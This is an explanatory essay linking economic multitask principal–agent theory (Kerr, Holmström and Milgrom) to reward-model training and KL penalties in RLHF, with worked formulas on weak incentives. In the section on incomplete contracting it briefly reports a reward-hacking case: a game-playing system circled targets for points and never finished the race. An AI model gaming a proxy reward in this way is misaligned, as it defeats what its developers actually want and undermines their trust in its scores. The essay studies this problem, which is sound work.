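# Weak incentives in multitask agency theory and KL penalties in reward-model training

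## What goes wrong when one thing is rewarded and another is wanted?

Multitask agency theory is the branch of economics concerned with how an employer should pay for a job made up of several kinds of work when the employer can measure only some of them. In reward-model training, AI developers first train a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that its answers get high scores from the first model. In both cases, someone wants a result but can measure only part of it, and rewards that part.

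Economists and AI developers have both found ways to limit how strongly an imperfect measure is pursued. Economists, beginning with a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, found that the best contract may reward such a measure only weakly, or not at all. AI developers often use a KL penalty, which lowers the language model's reward as it moves away from its starting behaviour.

The classic description of this problem comes from Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, who published it in 1975 and updated it twenty years later. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) starts from a premise that Kerr thinks hardly anyone disputes: people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or at least pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Most of the article describes organizations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping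 for another.

### Professors, doctors and claims clerks

Kerr writes that society hopes professors will take care over their teaching but rewards them almost entirely for research. Teaching prizes go to a few people and carry little money, and bad teaching is rarely punished. Publications also help more when a professor changes jobs, because another university can read a list of articles, while good teaching is hard to document and counts for little with the next employer. A professor with limited time therefore acts rationally by spending it on research, even though this harms students. The harm comes from the lost teaching hours, not from the research itself. Students face similar incentives. Grades are supposed to show what someone has learned, but graduate schools, employers and parents reward the grade, so fraternities keep files of old examinations and students buy term papers.

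In medicine, two kinds of error carry different penalties. A doctor who calls a sick person healthy risks guilt, embarrassment and a lawsuit. A doctor who calls a healthy person sick risks much less, and may gain a steady customer. The 1995 version of Kerr's paper adds a case from Broward County, Florida, where three court-appointed experts examined any elderly or disabled person whose competence was in question. A psychiatrist earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. The person's own court-appointed attorney earned $325 for losing the case and $175 for winning it. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity, about 95 percent. The fees are plainly perverse, but the 95 percent rate is weaker evidence of their effect than Kerr suggests, because he doesn't compare Broward with a county that paid flat fees, and families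 may mostly bring such cases when the answer is already clear.

A large insurer in the eastern United States wanted the clerks in its group health claims division to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Underpaid policyholders complained, but overpaid ones usually kept quiet, so the count missed most overpayments. Physicians' statements often left it unclear which of two operations, with different benefits, the patient had undergone. A clerk who wrote to ask would fall behind on another standard, the percentage of claims paid within two days, so new clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

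The firm gave raises once a year. "Outstanding" workers, at most two per section, got 5 percent, and nearly everyone else got 4 percent. Workers who might have been fired for negligence at many other companies got 3 percent. But a clerk who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise. Clerks therefore had more to gain from good attendance, which protected a raise of four or five percent, than from outstanding work, which added one percentage point. Kerr says the firm hoped for performance but rewarded attendance, and got attendance. Even attendance was only partly measured, since the firm counted absences but ignored their length. A clerk in danger of a third absence could prolong the second by staying home sick until the first was more than six months old.

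### Kerr's four causes

Kerr suggests four reasons that may help explain why such systems are so common. One is fascination with an "objective" criterion. Managers look for simple, countable standards, which may work well in the predictable parts of an organization but tend to displace the goal elsewhere. Another is overemphasis on highly visible behaviour. For example, baskets are easier to see than passes to a teammate, and publications are easier to see than teaching.

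The third cause is hypocrisy. The people who set the reward may be getting just what they want, whatever they say in public. Kerr's example is judicial elections in parts of the United States where every candidate promises to be tough on crime, but defence attorneys pay for much of a judge's campaign and the law bars prosecutors from contributing. The fourth cause is a concern for morality or equity that overrides efficiency. Voters who feel obliged to choose between two candidates cannot easily punish both for being vague. An army that rotates soldiers home after a fixed tour shares the danger more fairly than one that keeps them until the war is over, but it may fight less well.

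Only the first two of Kerr's causes are problems of measurement. A better measure doesn't fix hypocrisy, because the stated goal was never the real one, or the fourth cause, where the organization has knowingly traded some performance for something else it values. Economists took up the measurement problems. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, names the objective criterion and the visible behaviour as Kerr's two main causes and omits the others. Organizational researchers have kept looking for more causes. *On the folly of principals' power* adds the psychology of people in managerial roles, which it argues makes good incentives harder for them to design.

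### What Kerr recommended

Kerr concluded that managers should change their reward systems to reward the behaviour they want, rather than reward people less. He tells them to start by finding out what their system currently rewards, and warns them to expect a surprise. He grants that some soldiers will be patriotic and some employees will care about their work without any formal reward, but says an employer who relies on this is merely lucky. In his view, the formal system should "positively reinforce desired behavior, not constitute an obstacle to be overcome." Manzoni (2008), in *On the folly of hoping for A*, also reads Kerr as urging organizations to align their reward systems with the behaviour they want.

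Kerr's comparison of two wars shows what he considers a good reward. An American soldier in the Second World War went home when the war was won, so taking the next hill, however dangerous, brought him closer to going home. In Vietnam, a soldier went home when his tour of duty ended, whether or not the war was won, and a mutineer was more likely to be sent for rest than punished. Kerr admits that this is somewhat oversimplified, and the two wars did differ in many ways besides the rules on going home.

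In the 1995 text, Kerr says the insurer's raises made a bad situation "even worse", because the gap between 4 and 5 percent was too small for many employees to care about. His complaint is that the firm barely rewarded good work. But he also notes that employees tended to ignore the informal rule about paying out when in doubt, because an error cost them only one percentage point of their raise. The 1975 version emphasized this effect and treated the small raises as something that partly neutralized the bad measure.

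Both versions can be right. A one-point gap gave the clerks little reason to work hard, and equally little reason to overpay claims to keep complaints down. Which effect matters more depends on how bad the measure is and how well the clerks would work without performance pay. Kerr's example contains the elements of an argument for weak incentives, but he recommends nothing on this basis, and a reader needs to know the later economics to see the argument.

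In the 1975 article, Kerr also considers two remedies that the update omits. An organization could hire only people who already share its goals, or it could train its existing employees to share them. Kerr thought the research of the time gave little hope for either, which left changing the reward system. The original also included survey data from a manufacturing company on whether employees expected approval or disapproval for things like taking a risk that turns out badly or always agreeing with the boss. Kerr later said he added data as a compromise after reviewers objected to the manuscript's tone. Such a survey can't show how employees would have behaved under a different reward system, so the article's argument still rests on its examples and on how familiar they feel.

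Kerr's advice also depends on the principal being able to see the desired behaviour well enough to reward it, a condition he does not dwell on. In one of the everyday examples in his postscript, a neighbour's boy gets five dollars for cutting the lawn, after the householder has inspected it. This works because anyone can see whether a lawn has been cut, but nobody can inspect a semester of teaching that way. The folly is a correctable mistake when the principal can see the desired behaviour that clearly, but otherwise the principal has no way to follow the advice to "reward B instead".

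### A defence of rewarding A

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, object to Kerr on different grounds. They argue that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward system that looks inconsistent may be a sensible response. They describe three conditions under which this happens. The first is when an organization's practical work does not fit its official culture. A police department presents itself as a crime-fighting bureaucracy with a chain of command, but much of its officers' useful work resembles social work, and rewarding only the activities that support the official goals would harm both the force and the citizens it serves. The second is when an organization is going through great change. In the environmental clean-up of Eastern Europe, supporting a highly polluting factory for a while could serve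 the long-term aim, even though it would look foolishly inconsistent at the time. The third is when the organization's structure has one person report to two managers, as in a matrix organization, where an employee answers to one manager for a product and to another for a professional function.

In such conditions, Boettger and Greer would rather teach people to handle inconsistent demands than hold the organization responsible for removing those demands. They describe Kerr as working towards an organization in which "no one needs goodness", whereas they would make goodness part of the talent a person brings to the job.

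This argument defends leaving some good behaviour unrewarded, rather than making rewards weak, and it relies heavily on training, a remedy in which Kerr had little faith. In the matrix example, an employer could measure both goals and pay for a weighted mixture of them only if the right weights stayed fixed. In the police and factory cases the weights change with the situation, so somebody has to use judgment on the spot. The examples show that the problem can persist even when measurement is good. Manzoni also sees a problem with the remedy of aligning incentives. He argues that accounting researchers after Kerr reduced reward systems to incentive pay and neglected the other ways companies shape behaviour. Drawing on work in economics and psychology, he suggests that an intense effort to align incentives may be self-fulfilling and hence counter-productive.

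### The economists' vocabulary

Economists call the party that wants something done the principal and the party that does it the agent. The insurer is a principal, and each claims clerk is an agent. The true objective is what the principal wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The performance measure is the observable quantity that the agent's pay depends on, here the count of returned checks and complaints.

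For a long time, the standard economic model did not distinguish between what is rewarded and what is wanted. An agent produces output, chance disturbs it, and the principal pays according to the result. The main reason to keep incentives weak is that a cautious agent dislikes having pay depend on luck. Output stands for everything the principal cares about apart from wages, so any increase the agent produces helps the principal. Gibbons (1998), in *Incentives in Organizations*, surveyed newer models of performance measurement that sharpen Kerr's argument. Three years later, Gibbons wrote that, to his embarrassment, the old model "cannot even express Kerr's title".

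He repairs the old model by replacing its single symbol with two. Let y be the agent's total contribution, which no court can enforce a contract on, and let p be the performance measure. The wage is then s + bp, where s is a fixed salary and b is the incentive strength, or how much pay rises per unit of p. Suppose the agent can put effort into two activities, a₁ and a₂. If y = a₁ + a₂ and p = a₁, both activities are valuable but the contract pays for only one, which is roughly the professor's situation. If y = a₁ and p = a₁ + a₂, the agent can earn money through an activity that contributes nothing. Something like this happened at Sears, one of Gibbons's modern examples of Kerr's folly. Until 1992, Sears paid its car mechanics based on the profits from repairs customers authorized, and mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs. In the extreme case, where y depends only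 on a₁ and p only on a₂, paying for p creates no value, whatever b is.

### Training a model on human judgments

After the first phase of its training, a language model can continue a text, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue a phrase about who was president of the United States in 2006. A large model fresh from the first phase names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. Further training needs a goal, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer.

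In reinforcement learning, a model produces something, receives a score, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), asking a person for every score would cost far too much, so developers use a model to supply the scores, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to raise the scores.

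The second step turns choices into numbers. Human labelers see a prompt x and two answers to it, and mark one as better. The reward model assigns each answer a score r(x, y). *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, under which the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

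If two answers have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. They should prefer an answer that leads by one point about 73 percent of the time, and one that leads by two points about 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer to prompt x that the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

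In the third step, the language model is called a policy. A policy, written π(y | x), is the set of probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers y to a prompt x, and training changes those probabilities. Developers measure how far the policy has moved from a fixed earlier version, called the reference policy, which is typically the model as it stood after the first step (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). They then look for the policy that maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy, called the KL penalty.

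The reward model's score is the proxy reward, which stands in for the true objective of answers as good as the developers want. Like the insurer's count of complaints, it captures only part of that objective. The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, but it also scores answers unlike any the labelers saw. It learns the labelers' habits along with their considered judgment. Lambert lists length bias among the known complications and calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", which leaves the training prone to optimizing the score too far. Developers can partly repair the measure. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes an iterative version of the training, in which people judge the updated model's answers and the developers refine the reward model on the new judgments. This resembles Kerr's remedy, although the comparison is an inference that the book does not make.

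According to Lambert, this later training now includes both RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use where they can check whether an answer is correct. The measurement problem is at least smaller in those domains. Developers still use RLHF for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

### Who draws the comparison

AI researchers have drawn the connection to Kerr themselves. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites his article to show that the problem of setting the right objective is not unique to machines, and identifies it with the principal–agent problem in economics. *Law Informs Code* (2022) calls the article a classic on misspecified rewards for human agents and applies it to AI agents, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites it in a similar context. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*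 (2021) treats a system's designers as the principal and the system as the agent, and traces the conflict between them to the gap between proxy reward and true objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying AI rewards as closely related to the principal–agent problem.

The table below applies that published pairing of roles to Kerr's insurer and a chatbot developer. This comparison is an illustration that does not appear in any of these works.

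| Role | The insurer | Training on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The insurance company | The developer |
| Agent | A claims clerk | The language model in training |
| What earns the reward | Few returned checks and complaints (performance measure) | The reward model's score (proxy reward) |
| True objective | Accurate payment of claims | Answers as good as the developer wants |

The parallel is imperfect, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted when they drew it. The agents economists study are people with their own desires, whereas an artificial agent is misaligned only because its designers have not managed to specify what they want. If the designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in.

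In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward function to an employment contract and argue that both are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, working out and encoding the ones they can think of takes time and money, and they don't know how to put some of what they want into a reward. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system found that it could get a high score by circling around the targets, and it never finished the race. That mistake was easy to see afterwards and presumably easy to fix, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards in general "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

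Citing the 1991 multitask model, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that when some important outcomes are hard to reward, designers may sometimes do better to reward a measurable outcome less than they could, or to leave it out of the reward. A self-driving car, for example, might get only a modest reward for speed, so that the much less reliable rewards for cooperating with other drivers still affect how it drives. They offer this as a lesson from economics and do not test it.

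Kerr's answer to a bad reward was to find a better one, and this is hard to argue with when a better one exists. The problem is harder when a principal has improved the measure as far as anyone knows how and it still captures only part of what matters. Should the principal then pursue that measure less hard?

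## When does the multitask model recommend weak incentives, or none?

Most employees earn a fixed wage or salary, even in jobs where the employer could count part of what they produce. Economists once found this hard to explain, because the standard theory of pay implied that an employer with any usable measure of output should tie at least some pay to it. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proposed that fixed pay can make sense because an agent with several tasks shifts effort towards the ones that earn money. Paying for one task can therefore lose the principal more on the other tasks than it gains on that one.

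The 1991 paper's opening example is a dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills that standardized tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in speaking and writing. They thought a fixed wage would be better than pay based on the few things a test can measure. The paper's model gives the conditions under which the opponents are right.

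### The model

An agent chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The list of efforts is t = (t₁, …, tₙ). This effort brings the principal a benefit B(t) and costs the agent C(t), a private cost in money terms that covers tiredness, boredom and lost time. The principal cannot see t, and sees only signals of it:

x = μ(t) + ε

Here μ(t) is the part of the signal that effort controls, and ε is normally distributed noise. Pay is a linear function of the signals. With one signal, the wage is w = s + αx, where α is the incentive strength and corresponds to b in Gibbons's s + bp.

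The agent dislikes risk, and the number r measures how much. If the noise has variance σ², the wage has variance α²σ², and the agent treats this uncertainty as equivalent to losing ½rα²σ² in money. The principal does not mind risk. When the two parties' payoffs are added together, the wage cancels out, because the agent receives whatever the principal pays. This leaves the joint surplus:

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

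The salary s divides the joint surplus between the principal and the agent without changing its size. The best contract therefore maximizes that surplus, given that once the principal sets α, the agent chooses the efforts t that maximize the agent's own expected gain, αμ(t) − C(t).

Holmström and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that straight-line pay, which the model assumes, is the best form of contract when an agent works continuously and can watch the results build up. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains why with the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who has already reached the target, or has no hope of reaching it, does better by pushing sales into the next month. A constant commission removes this incentive. The 1991 paper describes the model as best suited to pay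 over a short period, such as a month or a quarter, but acknowledges using it more broadly because it is so easy to work with.

### Why one task could not explain a fixed wage

Suppose there is only one task, and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal. The agent works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it pays, so C′(t) = α. Maximizing the joint surplus then gives:

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²C″)

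C″ is the rate at which the agent's marginal cost of effort rises. When C″ is small, a little more incentive pay brings a lot more work, so the optimal incentive is stronger. Noise and risk aversion both weaken it. The optimal incentive always lies between zero and one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) notes that the contract approaches a fixed salary only as risk or risk aversion tends to infinity.

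A small enough commission is always worth paying, because its gain grows in proportion to the commission rate α, while its cost in risk grows with α². Suppose rσ² = 1 and C″ = 1, and the agent on a fixed wage already works up to the point where extra effort has no cost. A commission of 0.01 then raises the benefit by 0.01, while the risk costs only 0.00005.

The one exception is when even the first moment of work is unpleasant, so that C′(0) is positive. The agent then does nothing until α reaches C′(0). At that point the risk already costs ½r[C′(0)]²σ², and the principal may decide that no effort is worth paying for. This can't explain salaried employees, because the agent here does no work at all.

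The one-task theory also includes the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell published in 1979. Under this rule, a principal should base pay partly on any signal that adds information about what the agent did. The rule would favour counting test scores in teachers' pay, since they carry some information about teaching. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the rule applies only to the simplest case, where effort has one dimension. With several tasks, the best contract may ignore an informative measure.

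### Two tasks, one of them unmeasured

Now give the teacher two tasks. Let t₁ be effort on basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and t₂ be effort on higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The only signal is x = t₁ + ε. If the teacher puts some effort into both tasks under the best contract, Holmström and Milgrom find that the incentive strength on the test score is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

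This is equation (7) in their paper, and lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the same formula. B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task becomes more costly as the agent does more of it.

C₁₂ shows how effort on one task changes the cost of extra effort on the other. When it is positive, effort on one task raises that cost, as when both tasks draw on the same eight-hour day, and economists call the tasks substitutes. When it is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, and the tasks are complements. For example, a teacher who prepares a good arithmetic lesson may find it easier to lead a discussion about reasoning afterwards. When C₁₂ is zero, effort on one task doesn't change the cost of extra effort on the other.

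When α₁ rises, the teacher puts more effort into t₁. The teacher earns nothing for t₂, and so chooses the level at which one more unit would be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Each additional unit of t₁ therefore displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of t₂, and the principal loses B₂ for each of those. The formula's numerator is the value of one more unit of measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces.

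In the denominator, C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of measured effort rises when the teacher readjusts effort on the other task. It plays the same role as C″ in the one-task formula, so equation (7) is that formula with a net value in place of the full value.

The argument for always paying a small commission now fails, because the loss from displaced effort grows in proportion to α₁, just as the gain does, so it matters even for the smallest commission. Some positive incentive is worthwhile if B₁ is larger than B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, and none is otherwise.

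### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Let the agent's cost be:

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁·t₂ − (t₁ + t₂)

With C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = c, rσ² = 1 and B₁ = 1, equation (7) reduces to α₁ = (1 − c·B₂)/(2 − c²). The last two columns of the table give t₁ and t₂.

| How the tasks interact | c | B₂ | Best α₁ | Efforts on a fixed wage | Efforts at the best α₁ |
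|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other easier | −0.5 | 1 | 0.86 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 3.14 and 2.57 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.50 and 1.00 |
| They compete | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.05 and 0.48 |
| They compete, and the unmeasured task is worth more | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.14 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.48 and 0.76 |

When the tasks are independent, the best incentive is the same as with one task. When each task makes the other easier, paying for test scores also improves the teaching that nobody measures, so the best incentive is stronger than with one task. An unmeasured task therefore justifies weak incentives only if it competes with the measured one.

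In the third row, the principal accepts some loss of unmeasured effort in return for a larger gain in measured effort. The joint surplus is 2.00 with a fixed wage, about 2.10 at the best incentive, and 1.50 if the principal pays the full value of measured effort (α₁ = 1). Any incentive above about 0.57 is worse than none. In this example, a principal who does not know the best incentive loses much less by paying a fixed wage than by paying the full value of measured effort.

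Measuring the same task better would help only partly. If the test had no noise, the best α₁ in the third row would rise from 0.29 to 0.50, still half of what a unit of measured effort is worth. The incentive would remain weak because of the displaced effort, which no improvement in the test can fix.

The fourth row has a negative incentive, which means charging the teacher for good test results. Holmström and Milgrom note that equation (7) allows this, but that an agent can often reduce measured performance at no personal cost. A teacher who lost money for every correct answer could easily get students to give more wrong ones. If the agent can do this freely, a negative incentive is useless and the best choice is zero. A fixed wage is then best even with a perfectly accurate measure, because the formula for the fourth row still gives a negative incentive, −0.25, when there is no noise.

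### When the principal can measure both tasks

Holmström extends the argument to a seller whose employer can measure both tasks. The employer can count the quantity sold exactly, but the firm's reputation also matters, and customer feedback is a noisy measure of it because unhappy customers write in more often than happy ones. If the tasks did not compete, the employer should pay the seller the full value of each sale and offer a weaker incentive for reputation.

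If sales and reputation do compete for the agent's effort, the employer should reduce the commission on sales. When the commission equals the full value of a sale, the burden on the agent of the last unit of selling effort equals its value to the firm, so the two parties together lose almost nothing if the agent doesn't make that effort. Reducing the commission slightly frees effort for reputation, where the employer is getting too little.

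With the cost function from the worked example, c = 0.5, and both tasks worth 1, the best commission on sales is 1 when feedback measures reputation perfectly. It falls to 0.75 when rσ² for the feedback is 1, and approaches 0.50 as the feedback becomes worthless. The measure of sales is perfect throughout, so the commission falls only because the employer cannot measure reputation well. This limit agrees with equation (7), which gives 0.50 when there is a perfect measure of one task and none of the other.

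### Default effort

Default effort is the work an agent does, and how the agent divides it among tasks, when pay does not depend on performance. In the worked example, it comes from the last term of the cost function, −(t₁ + t₂), which makes the first part of any work pleasant. Holmström and Milgrom assume that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and needs incentives only to go beyond it.

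One-task models usually assume that an agent who is paid nothing for performance does nothing. Holmström and Milgrom explain in a footnote that this assumption is harmless with one task, because the amount of unpaid work doesn't affect the best contract. With several tasks, the amount of unpaid work affects the best contract a lot. If we remove the last term from the cost function and keep c = 0.5, the agent never does any of the unmeasured task, whatever the contract, so paying for the measured task displaces nothing. The best α₁ then rises from 0.29 back to 0.50, as if the unmeasured task did not exist.

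Weak incentives are therefore a way to protect work that the agent would do without a reward. If teachers on a fixed salary would not teach reasoning, lowering the reward for test scores cannot make them start. Kerr thought an employer who relied on unrewarded effort was merely lucky. In the multitask model, the best contract depends on whether the agent would make that effort. Holmström and Milgrom assume, without trying to prove it, that teachers care about higher-order thinking.

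At the other extreme, the agent already wants what the principal wants. The 1991 paper mentions this case, in which B = −C and a contract with no performance pay achieves the best possible result. Most jobs presumably fall between the two extremes, and an employer cannot learn where a given job falls by watching people who already work on commission.

### The home contractor

Under equation (7), the best incentive is usually weak and only sometimes zero. Holmström and Milgrom's first proposition describes a case where it is always zero. They begin by observing that commercial construction contracts often include payments or penalties to make the builder finish on time, while home remodelling contracts seldom do, even though delays are common and can badly disrupt a household.

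Their explanation is that commercial construction is more standardized, so a commercial buyer can specify quality and check it. A homeowner can easily see whether the work finished on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Let t₁ be attention to finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and t₂ be attention to quality, which the homeowner cannot. (The paper numbers these tasks the other way round.) The model makes these assumptions:

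- Both kinds of attention are valuable, but the job is worth nothing without some attention to quality, so B(t₁, 0) = 0 however punctual the contractor is.
- The contractor's cost depends only on total attention, C(t₁ + t₂). An hour costs the same whichever task it goes to.
- The contractor willingly works up to some total t̄ without performance pay. At that point C′(t̄) = 0, and t̄ is the total that costs the contractor least.
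- A contractor who is indifferent between two ways of dividing the time follows the homeowner's wishes.

The best linear contract is then a fixed payment (α = 0), even if the contractor does not mind risk (Proposition 1).

With a fixed payment, the contractor works for a total of t̄ and does not care how to divide it. The homeowner asks for the division that gives the largest benefit, B*, which is more than zero. The contractor bears no risk, so the homeowner pays no risk premium and the joint surplus is B* − C(t̄).

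With any positive payment for punctuality, moving an hour from quality to punctuality raises the contractor's pay without changing the cost of effort. The contractor therefore moves every hour to punctuality, and the job, with no attention to quality, has no value. The joint surplus is then minus the contractor's cost of effort, minus any cost of risk. Since C(t̄) is the lowest possible cost of effort, this surplus is at most −C(t̄), which is less than B* − C(t̄).

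With a negative payment, the contractor ignores punctuality and spends all the time on quality. The homeowner could request the same division of time under a fixed payment, without adding any risk. A negative payment therefore cannot do better than a fixed one, which completes the proof.

The main comparison does not depend on noise, so the result would hold even if the homeowner could measure the finishing date perfectly. It also holds for a tiny bonus, because a contractor who is indifferent between two uses of an hour needs only a cent to prefer one of them.

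### What the proof needs

This extreme response comes from assuming that effort is perfectly substitutable between tasks. In the worked example, each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, so a small bonus shifts only a little effort. Real contractors probably behave more like that, since few people would abandon all care for one extra dollar. If so, a weak incentive would suit most jobs, with a fixed wage as the limiting case.

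For a fixed payment to be best, the unmeasured task also has to be important enough. Suppose the job is worth √t₁ + v√t₂, so that punctuality has some value even without quality, and v is the importance of quality. Let the contractor's cost be ½T² − T, where T is total attention, and assume the contractor does not mind risk. Default effort is then T = 1, and a fixed payment gives a joint surplus of √(1 + v²) + ½. If the homeowner instead gives up on quality and pays for punctuality, the best incentive is about 0.42 and gives a surplus of about 1.60. The fixed payment is better only when v is above about 0.47.

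An agent who puts in no effort by default will do no work for a fixed payment. When quality is essential, a bonus for finishing on time does not help either, because it encourages only punctuality, which is worthless on its own. The fixed payment is still as good as any other contract based on the finishing date, but only because none of them produces anything of value.

The case for a fixed payment depends heavily on an assumption that is easy to overlook, that an indifferent contractor follows instructions. Nothing in a fixed-payment contract makes the contractor divide the time as the homeowner wants. If the contractor slightly prefers sanding floors to answering questions, the floors may be sanded beautifully while the questions go unanswered. A fixed wage removes the reward for doing the wrong thing without adding a reason to do the right one, so the employer has to rely on the agent's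 goodwill or on some means of direction other than pay.

If the homeowner could find a rough measure of quality, a positive incentive might become worthwhile. Holmström shows that when effort is perfectly substitutable and both tasks are essential, the employer must pay the same rate for each, because otherwise the agent would put all the effort into the better-paid task. Suppose that total attention is worth 1 per unit when the agent divides it well, that C″ = 1, and that the measure of punctuality is perfect. The common rate is then 1/(1 + rσ²), where σ² is the noise in the measure of quality. It is 0.50 when rσ² is 1 and 0.10 when rσ² is 9. As the measure of quality becomes useless, the rate for both tasks tends to zero, even though punctuality is measured perfectly.

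Holmström and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to factories, where piece rates are fairly rare and usually come with careful checks on quality. They acknowledge another possible explanation for why home remodelling contracts lack clauses about finishing on time. Homeowners often change the design while work is under way, which would cancel such a clause. The proposition proves that unmeasured quality could explain the missing clauses, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

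### Employees and independent contractors

The economist Oliver Williamson observed that firms give their employees "low-powered" incentives, while independent contractors face "high-powered" ones because much more of their income depends on results. According to Holmström, Williamson explained this in 1985 by arguing that performance measures are less trustworthy inside a firm than in a market. The second proposition in the 1991 paper derives the same contrast from the competition between tasks.

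The agent again has two tasks. One produces output for sale now, with expected value B(t₁), and the employer can measure this output with some noise. The other maintains or improves an asset, such as a machine or a firm's reputation, with expected value V(t₂). Nobody can measure the change in the asset's value well enough to base pay on it, but the asset's owner gains or loses by it. The employer owns the asset if the agent is an employee, and the agent owns it if he or she is an independent contractor.

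Holmström and Milgrom assume that the principal prefers the effort an employee makes without incentives, divided well between output and care of the asset, to the best result from either task alone. An employee who earned any commission on output would neglect the asset, for the same reason that the home contractor neglects quality. The best contract for an employee is therefore a fixed wage.

The independent contractor has the opposite problem, because owning the asset already gives a strong reason to look after it. A contractor who earned nothing for current output would put too little effort into producing it. Whenever independent contracting is the better arrangement, the commission on output is positive, because it takes a strong incentive for output to balance the strong incentive from ownership.

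Which arrangement is better depends on risk. A fixed wage exposes the employee to no risk, so the surplus from employment does not change with the noise or with r. The contractor bears the noise in both the asset's value and the commission. Without noise, a contractor whose commission equals the full value of output would divide effort perfectly, which a fixed-wage employee never quite does. As noise or dislike of risk increases, contracting becomes less attractive until employment is better.

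Let output be worth √t₁ and the improvement in the asset be worth √t₂, with the same cost function as in the previous example and a perfect measure of output. Employment gives a joint surplus of about 1.91, while contracting gives about 2.11 minus ½rσ² for the risk in the asset's value. Employment is therefore better once rσ² is above about 0.39.

The result that an employee earns only a fixed wage again depends on perfect substitution. The paper notes that with a more general quadratic cost, an employee might earn some commission, but always less than an independent contractor would. That weaker claim is closer to what Williamson described. Researchers can compare it with real sales forces and franchises, and it does not require the investments tied to one relationship that other theories of the firm relied on.

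Under the proposition, a weak incentive on the measured task is best only when the agent also has a weak reason to do the unmeasured one. If ownership or anything else gives the agent a strong reason to do the unmeasured task, the measured task needs a strong incentive too.

### Faking in place of noise

Proposition 1 shows that the theory as a whole does not depend on workers disliking an uncertain income, even though risk aversion appears throughout these formulas. Holmström and Milgrom add in footnote 7 of their 1991 paper that costly manipulation can replace noise. If the agent can spend resources on making the measure look better, a stronger incentive causes more waste, and the principal must weigh that waste against the real work the incentive also produces. According to the footnote, a suitable manipulation cost would give exactly the same best incentives as the version with noise.

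The footnote does not include a formula for such a cost, but a simple one works. Suppose the agent can raise the measure by m without doing anything useful, at a personal cost of m²/(2k), so a larger k makes faking easier. Each unit of m earns α, so the agent chooses m = kα. The pay for this is a transfer from the principal to the agent, but the cost of faking reduces their combined surplus by ½kα². The cost of risk, ½rσ²α², has the same form, so the one-task formula and equation (7) keep their form when k replaces rσ², even though the agent is indifferent to risk and the measure has no random noise.

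With one task, the best incentive becomes α = 1/(1 + kC″). If a measure is very easy to fake, the best incentive is very weak but not zero, because a small enough commission causes very little faking. To get zero, we again have to add a second task that competes for effort, or some other loss that begins with the first cent of performance pay. George Baker's model, which appeared soon afterwards, produces weak incentives because the performance measure misstates the value of the agent's actions.

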